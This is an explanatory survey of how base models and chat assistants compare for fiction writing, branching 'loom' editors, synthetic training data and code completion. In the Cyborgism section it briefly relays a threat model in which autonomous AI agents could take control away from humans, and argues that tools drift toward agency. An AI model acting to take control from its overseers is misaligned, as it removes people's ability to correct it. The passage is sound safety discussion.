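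In Peeperkorn and colleagues' formula, γ is the weight on the assistant, which implies that a higher γ would reduce diversity, though they remark that it would increase it. At γ = 1 the base model has no influence, and at γ = 0 it alone determines the choice among the tokens that the assistant allows.

The method made stories on the same prompt significantly more varied for four of the five assistants. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose word sequences became less varied. It had lost the least variety in post-training, so there was less to restore. Across all prompts together, recall rose for all five models, while precision held steady or improved slightly. Peeperkorn and colleagues describe the gains as modest.

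No one read the stories to judge their quality. Precision is higher when the output resembles forum stories, which gives some protection against nonsense but little indication of whether a reader would enjoy the result. The method also requires running two models with the same vocabulary and reading their token probabilities, so it is practical for open models but not for someone who uses a commercial assistant through a chat window.

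### What readers prefer

Automated judges are especially unreliable when a person wrote one of the stories. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a widely used method of scoring stories with a model. The method picked the better story in 94% of pairs when two models wrote the stories, but in only 54% when a person wrote one of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Comparisons between model and human writing therefore need human readers.

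The most detailed such study is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). They hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen.

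For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, except for the passages the test was based on. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. Each copy then learned to write the excerpts from their descriptions.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work. The study reports odds ratios, which correspond to these shares of comparisons won by the AI passage:

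| Readers | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The trained writers clearly disliked the prompted assistants' work, while the general readers rated its quality slightly above that of the human passages. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The general readers agreed with one another only a little more often than chance, so their 57% is an average over very different tastes. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in The New York Times in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

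Fine-tuning seems to have removed much of what makes assistant prose recognisable. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers were less likely to prefer a passage if Pangram scored it as more AI-like. Clichés explained only about 16% of that effect. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, before any human editing.

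These results suggest that a writer can get good AI prose without a base model. GPT-4o had already been post-trained, and further training on one author's books was enough for expert readers to favor its prose. But that training taught the model to predict published human prose, token by token, which is close to what a base model learns. The result also fits Branwen's claim that the chatbot style hides an ability to write better.

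The study didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better with the same 20 excerpts. It also tested only one fine-tuned passage per author, so it doesn't show whether 50 passages would resemble one another. In the direct comparisons described earlier, assistants did better on preference and base models did better on originality.

Blind tests also don't measure how readers react once they know a text is AI-generated. According to *StoryScope*, the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after claims that about 78% of it was AI-generated.

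### The models behind a fiction service

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories, has offered models that continue a user's text since 2021. Its current line-up, according to NovelAI's *Models*, mixes several kinds of foundation:

| Model | Released | Foundation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xialong | March 2026 | GLM-4.6, fine-tuned on stories | 355 billion |
| GLM-4.6 | October 2025 | Zhipu AI's assistant, without further tuning | 355 billion |
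| Erato | September 2024 | Llama 3 70B base, with more pretraining and fine-tuning on stories | 70 billion |
| Kayra | July 2023 | NovelAI's own model, trained from scratch | 13 billion |

Writing by completion has therefore continued even where the underlying model is no longer a base model. NovelAI built Erato from a base model, but it built its newest and largest storytelling model from an assistant, GLM-4.6. The company wanted to keep GLM-4.6's knowledge and coherence while making it adapt better to a user's style.

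Users still write documents for Xialong much as they would for a base model. NovelAI recommends starting with a line that gives the author, title, tags and genre to keep the model focused. In the service's text adventures, however, the software passes the player's moves to Xialong as instructions. An assistant's training is useful there because the model should carry out commands such as "open the door".

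Repetition was a common complaint about the older models, which sometimes copied earlier parts of a story or the user's background notes. NovelAI used reinforcement learning to discourage this in Xialong and says its presets no longer need a repetition penalty. Yet on its model page, the company contrasts Xialong with models trained by reinforcement learning, promising different outcomes on each retry and more varied names. NovelAI gives no measurements for either claim. If both are true, what a storytelling model is rewarded for matters more than whether it was trained with reinforcement learning.

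## Exploring many continuations in a branching editor

A writer who uses a base model generates far more text than they keep, and an ordinary editor makes it awkward to return to the unused text. A branching editor, or loom, stores every continuation as a branch of a tree. Reynolds and McDonell introduced the idea in *Multiversal views on language models* (2021), with an editor they had built for GPT-3. They describe a language model as a "multiverse generator" because it continues the same opening differently each time.

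The work goes in a cycle:

1. The writer types an opening, which becomes the root of the tree.
2. The software asks the model for several continuations and attaches each one as a branch.
3. The writer reads them, picks one and edits it if necessary.
4. The software sends everything from the root to the end of that branch back to the model and asks for several more.
5. When a path goes stale, the writer returns to an earlier point and takes another branch or generates new ones.

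After two rounds, the lighthouse story might look like this:

```
The boat came on Thursday with flour, paraffin and the wrong man.
├── He was wearing Tom's coat.
│   ├── "Where's Tom?" I said. He went on counting the flour.
│   └── It fitted him better than it had ever fitted Tom.  <- current path
├── Nobody had told him about the stairs.
└── We signed for him anyway.
```

The model receives only the current path, so its next passage can't refer to the man counting flour. The writer can still return to his branch later.

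The original software has a tree view and a reading view, which shows one path as continuous text. According to the project's page (socketteer's *loom*), users can bookmark passages, save an edited passage beside the original, and attach hidden background notes to any point in the tree. The page also describes the program as unstable and poorly documented.

### Plotting the possible next tokens

Another view in the same program, the "block multiverse", plots probabilities before the writer commits to any text. Each possible next token appears as a block whose height shows its probability. In the earlier example, the lamp would fill 50% of the first column, the candle 30% and the fire 20%. The next column divides each block among the tokens that could follow it. If the model gives "in" a 40% chance after "fire", that sequence takes up 40% of 20%, or 8% of the full height.

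Clicking on "fire" enlarges its block to fill the window. The software divides the probabilities inside the block by 20%, so "in" grows from 8% to 40%. The user can then request more tokens from that point. If the user enters a real continuation, the program colours its path black, which shows where the author chose a word that the model gave a low probability. In text the model has already written, the user can select a token, step through the alternatives and swap one in.

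With only three options per token, such a plot has 59,049 possible sequences after ten tokens. Reynolds and McDonell also describe adaptive branching, in which the software splits the text where the model's prediction is uncertain and continues without splitting where one token is nearly certain, as after "Once upon a", where the alternatives would mostly be mistakes.

### Two branches from gpt-4-base

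*First Cloth* (2026) records a small real tree, made on 9 June 2026 to test a new loom called coloom. The model was gpt-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without assistant training that OpenAI never offered to the general public. The prompt was "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the software requested two continuations. It also saved the five most likely first tokens with their log probabilities. Raising e, about 2.718, to the power of a log probability gives the probability:

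| First token | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15.3% |
| and | −2.39 | 9.2% |
| weaving | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| the | −3.35 | 3.5% |
| their | −3.58 | 2.8% |
| as (not in the top five) | −3.78 | 2.3% |

One branch began with "working" and became a romance between a woman called Becky and the machine. The other began with "as" and became a story in which a boy helps the loom grow into a computer while an old woman becomes more and more distant. That text stops at the token limit on the word "Thoughts".

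The top five tokens add up to only about 36% of the probability. With two branches, there was an 87% chance that at least one would start with a token outside the list, so it is unsurprising that the second branch did. Its first word was only slightly less likely than "their", so most of what makes this branch the stranger one, as *First Cloth* calls it, must have come from later draws.

With a spread like this, a writer who draws a handful of samples will probably see several different kinds of sentence begin. The spread also depends on the temperature setting. "Working" was about 7 times as likely as "as", and a temperature of 0.7 would raise that ratio to 15. But these figures come from one prompt, so they don't show how base models behave in general, and *First Cloth* gives no figures for an assistant continuing the same line. *First Cloth* also presents the words "human or machine" in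 the romance as unprompted, although the prompt ended with almost the same phrase.

### How much the person contributes

Suppose a writer generates five continuations at each of four points and picks one each time. They read 20 passages and choose one of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible paths. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, so a choice among 625 carries log₂ 625, or about 9.3 bits.

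If the writer had read the same 20 passages as five complete stories of four passages each, they could only have chosen one story in five, which is 2.3 bits. Branching therefore gives four times as much control for the same amount of reading. But the writer has to choose each passage before seeing where it leads. The model never writes most of the 625 stories, and the best one may start with a dull passage. The writer can limit this risk by doing more of the reading near the opening. *the compleat cybornaut* (2023), a guide to working with looms, describes a team that generated five to ten continuations near the root and fewer than three a few levels later.

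Even so, 9.3 bits is very little compared with what random sampling contributes. In the gpt-4-base example, sampling "as" contributed 5.5 bits, more than two of the writer's choices combined. If the four passages total 400 tokens and each token contributes three bits on average, sampling contributes about 1,200 bits.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar point without the mathematics. He estimates that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, so someone who writes a 100-word prompt leaves nearly all of them to the program. In *Endless Forms Most Similar*, Kreminski (2025) calls the result a "dearth of the author", in which a little human intent is spread over a lot of text. Kreminski accepts that repeated generation and selection put more intent into a work. But the finished piece is the same length either way, so an audience can't tell how many drafts its maker rejected.

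Bits measure control, though, and a few choices can still make a large difference to quality. Suppose readers score passages out of 10. A base model's passages average 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and an assistant's average 6.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve and the writer always recognises the best passage, the chosen one will score on average:

| Passages read | Base model | Assistant |
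|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 7.4 |

These scores are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the base model's outputs vary more and its average isn't too far behind. The improvement from 5.0 to 7.3 depends on both the writer's taste and the model's variety. A writer who chose at random would still average 5.0, and so would one with excellent taste if all five passages were the same. One way to measure the writer's contribution is to compare their finished stories with stories from the same prompts in which the software picked every branch at random.

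People who choose among a model's continuations can underestimate how much their choices improve the text. The pseudonymous researcher janus, who built the original loom, first used GPT-3 through the game AI Dungeon and then wrote a program that displayed up to a dozen continuations at once. The writing improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced that the model had been upgraded. It hadn't been, and janus later credited the improvement to choosing among continuations.

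### Cyborgism

That account comes from an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), a post that proposed using base models to speed up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A "cyborg" here is a person who works closely with a model through tools such as a loom and does all the steering.

Base models wander off topic and make unreliable assistants. The post argues that correcting these faults supplies the missing parts of an autonomous agent, and that such agents could eventually take control away from humans. It says the same about oracles, because answering hard questions well also requires pursuing a goal, staying on track and breaking problems into steps. Under the proposal, a human "cyborg" would leave the model as a predictor and supply the goals and long-term memory.

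The proposal also described some of the faults of base models as advantages. A company selling an assistant has to worry about its worst answers, but a researcher looking for ideas can discard those and keep the best. Base models also accept impossible premises and imitate many different people, while ChatGPT tends to return to one helpful character. Janus used base models almost exclusively, because choosing among continuations can only steer the text if they differ, and because the work rarely fitted the format of a chat.

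Janus generated from fewer than five to more than 100 continuations before choosing one. Janus usually branched again within a paragraph and often wrote very little by hand. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest single path was about 300 pages. For alignment work, janus used the model to draft posts, simulate researchers criticising ideas, and invent comment threads on unpublished drafts.

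Janus reported that GPT-3 was too weak to be of much direct help, and that the intensive work lasted only about six months. The main benefit was a better understanding of language models. Janus says this understanding led to an early explanation, in 2020, of why models do better when prompted to reason step by step, and made mode collapse easier to notice.

*the compleat cybornaut* also urges caution about technical alignment research, because there are probably few ways to design a safe AI and most variations on a good design will be wrong. It describes tasks such as reviewing literature and writing up results as more promising. It suggests exploring with a base model and then developing the best branches with an assistant. Its team did this with code-davinci-002 and GPT-4, but GPT-4 was also newer and stronger, so their experience can't show how much the assistant training helped.

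*Cyborgism* raises a serious objection to its own plan, which is that almost anything that makes a model more useful also seems to make it more of an agent. The post compares this to making a missile more accurate. Improving its shape and aim helps up to a point, but after that the missile has to steer itself. A loom also records thousands of human choices, which would be tempting data for training a model to make those choices and save the user time. Gwern Branwen's economic argument that tools tend to become agents is similar, but this version comes from people who wanted to prevent that.

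### Looms for base models and assistants

The original loom can now use models on the user's own computer as well as hosted ones, which matters more since OpenAI withdrew its base models. It has a small following, with 1,347 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *loom by socketteer*.

Other developers have built looms into programs people already use. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, designed for experimenting with base models. Pressing Ctrl and the space bar generates a chosen number of continuations from the cursor. *Branching Text Generation in Obsidian* describes another plugin, archnet, which works on a canvas of cards joined by arrows. It follows the arrows backwards from the selected card and combines the cards' text into a prompt. A writer can keep background notes on one card and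 a draft on another, and change the prompt by rearranging the arrows.

Some branching tools also support chat assistants. *logitloom* (2025) displays trees of possible tokens for both base models and assistants, and *Loom* describes a phone app, still in development, for branching chat conversations. Branching is useful in a chat even when the alternative replies are similar. If an assistant misunderstands a request, the user can reword the message before the mistake, so the failed exchange no longer influences the next reply.

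Assistants are less suitable than base models for finding unexpected continuations. According to *the compleat cybornaut*, loom users typically raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 or 1.3, because its answers hardly varied at lower settings and became incoherent at higher ones. For base models, the guide recommends temperatures between 0.5 and just above 1.

### Evidence beyond testimony

Most of the evidence for looms comes from the people who make and use them. Reynolds and McDonell describe what they learned over several months of testing and designing interfaces for writing with GPT-3, and *Cyborgism* acknowledges that much of the evidence for its approach is anecdotal.

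Kreminski cites several studies in which people who used other AI writing tools produced more similar work or felt less ownership of it, and attributes both effects to handing over creative decisions. Writers make more decisions in a loom than in a chat window, so the effects may be weaker there, but these studies don't show whether they are.

The best indirect support is the base model's win on originality in West and Potts's poetry contest, which rewarded the best of five poems. Picking the best of several candidates is also the basic step in a loom, although no one in that experiment repeated it to build a longer text. A direct test would compare writers using a base model in a loom, writers using the same model to produce complete drafts, and writers using an assistant in a loom. Each group would get the same number of passages to read, and readers would then judge the finished stories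 without knowing how they were made.

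## Generating synthetic training data

Synthetic data is training data written by a model. Developers use it where human-written text is scarce, expensive or private. A base model's samples are more varied than a chat model's, which is useful in training data, but they also contain more mistakes. A writer using a loom can read each passage and discard the bad ones, while someone who needs thousands of training examples has to use software to check them.

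### Why a training set needs variety and correctness

Chat assistants tend to generate training examples that are correct but repetitive, while base models tend to generate varied examples with more errors. A model trained on either set learns to imitate its faults. Suppose a developer wants a small model to solve school maths problems. If the model trains on a thousand correctly solved problems about sharing sweets, it learns division but little about speeds or percentages. If it trains on a thousand problems covering every topic, a third of them with wrong answers, it learns to make mistakes.

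Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, measure variety separately from resemblance to real text. They convert every text into a vector and compare a synthetic set with a reference set of real texts:

```
fidelity  = exp(−N / κ)
diversity = exp(−(W − N) / κ)
```

N is the average distance from a synthetic text to the nearest real one. W is the smallest average distance the synthetic texts would have to move to reproduce the whole reference set in the right proportions. κ is the average distance between two real texts.

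Suppose half the reference problems are about money and half about travel. All the problems on a topic are at one point, and the two points are a distance of 1 apart. Two problems drawn at random differ in topic half the time, so κ is 0.5. A synthetic set of only perfect money problems has N = 0, but half of it would have to move to the travel point, so W = 0.5. Its fidelity is 1 and its diversity is 0.37. A set that covers both topics equally, with every problem 0.25 away from the nearest real one, has a fidelity of 0.61 and a diversity of 1.

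Wang and colleagues generated several versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with controlled amounts of variety. Although the versions had similar fidelity, models trained on the less varied ones solved fewer real problems. Fidelity doesn't guarantee correctness, because a problem with a wrong answer can lie very close to the same problem with the right one. Developers still have to check the answers.

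### Early instruction sets

Base models wrote some of the earliest synthetic training sets. *Self-Foveate* (2025) dates attempts with small pretrained models to 2021 and says their limited capacity held them back. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method, gave the original GPT-3 a few example tasks, let it continue the list, removed near-duplicates and used some of the new tasks as examples in later rounds.

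Assistants soon took over this job. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) describes how Alpaca used text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model, to turn 175 starting tasks into 52,000 instructions, and how WizardLM used gpt-3.5-turbo to make existing instructions more complicated.

Instruction backtranslation, the method behind a model called Humpback, uses a LLaMA base model fine-tuned to read a passage from the web and write a request that the passage would answer. The passages serve as the answers in the training data, so the answers are human text and as varied as the web pages they come from.

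Later methods also relied on large collections of source material. Humpback used over 500,000 text segments, and OSS-Instruct, which produces programming exercises, used 80,000 code snippets. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) addressed the case where a developer has only a few examples, so the variety has to come from the model.

### How BARE works

BARE, short for Base-Refine, divides the work between a base model and an assistant:

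1. The developer chooses three examples, such as maths problems with worked solutions.
2. A base model receives a short description of the task, the three examples between start and end markers, and one more start marker. It continues with a new problem and solution.
3. The software repeats the same request until it has 1,000 drafts. Each draft is independent of the others.
4. An assistant receives the drafts one at a time. Its instructions are to correct errors, clear up ambiguities and match the style of the examples without changing the theme.

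In the main experiments, the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B did the two jobs, both at a temperature of 0.7.

One draft question asks how many buses a school must rent for 45 pupils if each bus holds 23. The base model's solution divided 45 by 23, got 1, and put the other 22 pupils in the school's van, which the question hadn't mentioned. The assistant kept the theme but added that the school has no van or other vehicle for the pupils, so the question has only one sensible answer. It then filled one bus with 23 pupils, counted 22 left over, and gave the answer as 2.

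### Variety of the drafts

Zhu and colleagues measured variety by the average cosine similarity between items' vectors, where lower scores mean more variety.

| Task | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Spam and legitimate emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.468 | 0.389 |

The base model was more varied on three of the four tasks, even though the assistant ran at a higher temperature of 1.0. Correction barely reduced the variety of the maths problems, which had a similarity of 0.305 afterwards.

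Predicting a program's output was the exception. The base model kept copying phrases from the three examples, as often happens with few-shot prompts, and the correction step didn't remove the repetition.

An assistant can also match the base model's variety on this measure. GPT-4o's maths problems had a similarity of 0.308 when it wrote each one in the role of a different person. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to incidental details about the personas and say the problems themselves changed little. The training results fit that explanation, since a small model solved 24% of real problems after training on the persona problems and 22% after training on problems GPT-4o wrote without personas.

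Asking GPT-4o for many problems in one reply gave 25%. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found a clearer benefit on a different task, classifying software requirements. Requesting twenty items per prompt produced more varied data than requesting one, and classifiers trained on it performed better.

### Results on school maths

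The student was a Llama 3.2 assistant with one billion parameters, which solved 21.8% of 500 GSM8K problems before extra training. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of it on 1,000 generated problems each. The table shows the percentage solved afterwards.

| Drafts written by | Not corrected | Corrected by Llama 70B | Corrected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B assistant | 17.8% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
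| Llama 70B base | 22.4% | 29.8% | 35.8% |

Training on uncorrected drafts did not improve the student. The assistant's drafts made it worse, and the base model's drafts left it about where it started. Training on problems that GPT-4o wrote from scratch also gave a score of 22.4%. Correcting the drafts helped in every case, and the best result was double the score from the Llama assistant's own problems.

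That doubling comes from both changing the drafter and adding a stronger corrector. With the same corrector, base drafts scored 4.4 points higher when Llama corrected them and 5.0 points higher when GPT-4o did. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o as the corrector added 5.4 to 6.0 points, so the choice of corrector mattered at least as much. On 500 questions, a gap of four or five points could be chance, although both gaps favor base drafts. The advantage of uncorrected base drafts is even less certain, because the paper gives the assistant's score as 17.8% in the main results and 22.4% in a later table. If the second figure is right, the base model had no advantage until the correction step.

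The prompts differed too. The assistants writing from scratch were told to keep their reasoning "very concise", but the base model and the correctors weren't. A small model probably learns more from a solution that spells out its steps, which may partly explain why GPT-4o did so much better at correcting problems than at writing them.

A model trained on a thousand real GSM8K problems scored 26.6%, lower than one trained on the base model's corrected drafts. Zhu and colleagues credit the quality and variety of the generated set. But the assistant's drafts, with a similarity of 0.421, also gave better results than the real problems after GPT-4o corrected the drafts. Some of the gain must therefore come from the solutions, which a much stronger model had checked and rewritten.

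### Other tasks and larger seed sets

Outside maths, the results depended on the size of the generator. These are the scores with the 70-billion-parameter models and Llama as the corrector:

| Task | Base | Assistant | BARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on retrieved documents | 53% | 55% | 54% |
| Medical questions on retrieved documents | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Predicting a program's output | 24.4% | 26.0% | 25.6% |
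| Sorting newsgroup posts | 29% | 30% | 49% |
| Detecting spam (F1 score, out of 1) | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.771 |

BARE outperformed the assistant on only two of the five tasks. With 8-billion-parameter models, it outperformed the assistant on all five, by one to 14 points on the first four. The two question-answering tests had only 100 questions each, so small differences on them mean little. A stronger corrector wasn't always better. When GPT-4o corrected the 70-billion-parameter base model's medical questions, the score fell from 79% to 63%.

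The advantage on maths also disappeared when the developer had more examples. Zhu and colleagues increased the pool of real problems from three to 3,000 and drew three at random for each prompt. The assistant's data quickly caught up with BARE, at around 100 examples, and after that both methods gave scores of roughly a third. A base model is therefore most useful to a developer who has a few examples and would struggle to get a hundred.

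### A test on telecom faults

Engineers at Ericsson tried the same division of labour on questions about network faults, where an invented detail could mislead a technician. In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to draft questions and answers from technical documents. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant then rewrote the drafts using the three most relevant passages, and an automatic check rejected anything vague, unanswerable or unsupported by those passages. They repeated the experiment on a set of telecom standards.

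| | Base | Assistant | Base drafts, assistant corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network faults: similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Network faults: share that passed | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Standards: similarity of questions | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Standards: share that passed | 21.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |

At these rates, 100 usable items about network faults would take about 3,000 attempts by the base model alone, 300 by the pair and 130 by the assistant. The pair needs more attempts than the assistant, but its questions overlap less. On the standards, the pair did better on both measures.

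The same 8-billion-parameter assistant wrote the assistant-only items, corrected the base drafts and scored everything, so it may have favoured its own writing. Shi and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the sets, so their results confirm that the method yields more varied items, but not that training on those items produces a better model.

Neither this test nor BARE used an assistant stronger than GPT-4o, which leading models have since far surpassed. A stronger assistant would probably correct a base model's drafts better, but whether it would still benefit from them is unknown.

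### Rewriting real documents

Developers who need billions or trillions of tokens usually get variety from the many documents they already have. An assistant rewrites each document in a new form, so the topics and facts come from the original. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common versions of this method, one that produces clear, well-organised prose like Wikipedia's and one that turns the content into questions and answers.

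*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes the simplest version. A model rewrites every real document several times as a Wikipedia article, at temperature 1. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. Training then draws on a stream of real documents and a stream that mixes real documents with rewrites, in a chosen proportion.

Web rewriting has been done at a far larger scale than the BARE experiments. Nemotron-CC rephrased two trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that web rewriting produced about 6.5 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, whose base checkpoints were trained on a good deal of synthetic text.

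Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested which kinds of rewritten web pages are useful for pretraining. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with only one billion parameters to rewrite good web pages, and mixed the rewrites in equal parts with the originals. They trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens of each mixture and averaged its scores on 12 tests.

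| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original pages plus maths problems based on them | 15.31 |
| Original pages plus tables | 14.83 |
| Original pages plus lists of common questions | 14.45 |
| Original pages plus tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, the best curated web collection tested | 13.77 |
| Original pages plus continuations | 13.73 |
| Original pages plus Wikipedia-style versions | 13.14 |
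| Original pages only | 11.82 |

The scores are low because the models were small and trained briefly, but changing the structure of a page helped more than rephrasing it. Continuing a page in the same style, the only task on the list that a base model could do without instructions, only matched ordinary curated text. But an assistant wrote those continuations, and the study didn't test any base model as a generator.

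Larger rewriters brought little benefit. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters produced maths problems that scored 14.76, slightly below those of the one-billion-parameter version. *BeyondWeb* (2025) likewise found that OLMo 2 7B, the weakest of its rewriters on standard tests, produced the best training data. Zhu and colleagues saw the opposite with GPT-4o on school maths, probably because BARE's corrector has to work out whether a solution is right, while a rewriter can take its facts from the page.

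Rewriting real text can preserve its variety well. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) proposes this as an alternative to generating text with base models, which need fragile prompts, or with assistants, whose output is repetitive. One collection of real text became slightly more varied after a model rewrote it to remove toxic content.

Documents can also supply the variety for synthetic instructions, as they did for Humpback. *FineInstructions* (2026) matched pretraining documents with 4.3 million request templates to produce about 1.08 billion instructions. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, but a single template could still appear nearly a million times. By the paper's formula, ten times as many documents use only about 1.7 times as many templates.

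### Private records

Rewriting medical notes or customers' messages is risky because the new version can keep personal details from the original. *EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating new records in the style of private ones, and compares the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B for this task.

The base model first writes candidate texts without access to any private data. Each private text then counts as a vote for the candidate most like it. The software adds random noise to the vote counts, and the two candidates with the highest resulting counts become the examples in every prompt. The software also calculates the average difference in the model's internal activity between private texts and generated ones, adds noise to it, and shifts the model's activity in the resulting direction while the model writes.

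The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about any one record. Adding or removing a record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance. The results below use ε = 5, which permits a factor of about 148. MAUVE measures realism by comparing the generated texts as a group with the real ones. Accuracy is how often a classifier trained on the generated texts labels real ones correctly.

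| Texts | Realism, base | Realism, assistant | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Accuracy, real training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 72.3 | 8.4 | 84.3% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 62.9 | 12.8 | 83.8% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| Biology abstracts | 62.2 | 35.8 | 86.0% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Reviews of research papers | 33.0 | 11.9 | 66.4% | 67.6% | 73.2% |

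The base model's texts were far more realistic in all four cases, but in three of them the classifier trained on the assistant's texts was slightly better. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also found that base models were closer to human style in English, with a Llama 3.1 base model the closest overall.

Realism may have helped so little because clear-cut examples can teach a classifier which words go with which verdict, even if they imitate real reviews poorly. The assistant's film reviews opened in only a few ways and were plainly positive or negative, while real reviewers often mix praise and complaint. A judge model rated the assistant's reviews as better written than the real ones.

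More realistic text from the same base model didn't make the classifier more accurate either. In a separate test on film reviews, with the stricter limit of ε = 3, the full method raised the base model's realism score from 28.6 with the two example texts alone to 67.8, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 84.7%. The choice of base model can matter more for accuracy. With the full method on business reviews, a classifier trained on text from Olmo 3 7B reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for Llama.

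## Completing code at the cursor

Base models suit code completion because the file is already a document and the text the programmer wants is its continuation, so nobody has to phrase a request. GitHub (2023) described the language model behind its coding tool Copilot as "at its core, just a document completion model". When a programmer pauses in the middle of a line, the editor shows a suggestion in grey, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. The programmer usually wants only one answer, whereas a novelist or a builder of training data can use many different ones.

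The suggestion also has to arrive before the programmer continues typing. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a completion model that JetBrains built for its code editors. JetBrains aimed to answer 90% of requests within half a second and kept the model to 4 billion parameters. An assistant that opens with a sentence of explanation uses part of that half second to generate text the editor has to discard.

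### Training a model to fill a gap

An ordinary next-token predictor sees only the text before the cursor, but programmers often work in the middle of a file. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, dealt with this by rearranging the training data. Earlier projects had tried similar rearrangements, but this paper showed that the method costs almost nothing and recommended it for all future models. It cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end. Here is a function that works out how much oil a lighthouse has left:

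```
def oil_left(litres, nights, per_night):
    used = nights * per_night
    litres -= used
    return litres
```

If the cuts fall on either side of the second line, the training text becomes:

```
(beginning)
def oil_left(litres, nights, per_night):
(end)
    litres -= used
    return litres
(middle)
    used = nights * per_night
(stop)
```

Each label in brackets stands for a special token that marks the start of a part or the end of the missing text. Training then continues as usual. When the model reaches the middle, it has already processed the end, which shows that the missing line must define `used`. Given only the beginning, `return litres - nights * per_night` would be just as good a guess, but the last two lines would then never run. In an editor, the software supplies everything up to the "middle" marker, and the model writes until it produces the stop token.

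Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without this change. Models trained with half the documents rearranged were just as good at ordinary left-to-right prediction, probably because the model still reads each of a document's three pieces from left to right. Rearranging 90% of the documents also did no harm, but rearranging all of them did.

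Adding infilling after pretraining took a lot of extra training. The researchers fine-tuned a model trained without any rearranged documents in 16 different ways. Only one caught up with a model that had learned infilling from the start, and it needed 50 billion extra tokens, half as many as the original training. Developers therefore have good reason to teach infilling during pretraining, though post-training the model into an assistant could still weaken the skill.

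The cuts work best at random characters. A programmer may pause after typing `us`, and the model then has to begin with `ed = nights`. If `used` is a single token, a model trained only on cuts between tokens has had no examples of the word split this way. A model trained with cuts between lines solved 1.5% of gaps with random boundaries, compared with 10% for cuts between tokens and 32% for cuts at any character.

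Some systems, including Mellum, put the text after the cursor first in the prompt, then the text before it, and the model then fills the gap. A model can store its calculations for text it has already read, but if that text changes, it must redo the calculations for everything after the change. In this order, typing only adds to the last part of the prompt, so most of the stored calculations remain valid. The order was also slightly more accurate in Bavarian and colleagues' tests, probably because the text before the cursor and the completion then form one continuous passage.

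### From keystroke to suggestion

The documentation for VS Code (2025), Microsoft's code editor, and the Mellum paper describe much the same process:

1. If a request for nearly the same text is already running, the editor reuses it instead of sending another.
2. The software gathers related code from the current file, other open files and the rest of the project, and builds a prompt.
3. The model fills the gap at the cursor. VS Code also asks for a prediction of the next edit elsewhere in the code, and uses it if there is no suggestion at the cursor.
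4. The model produces its stop token, or the software cuts the suggestion short. JetBrains' editors cut it where the current block of code ends.
5. The software tidies the indentation and syntax, and the editor decides whether to show one line or several.

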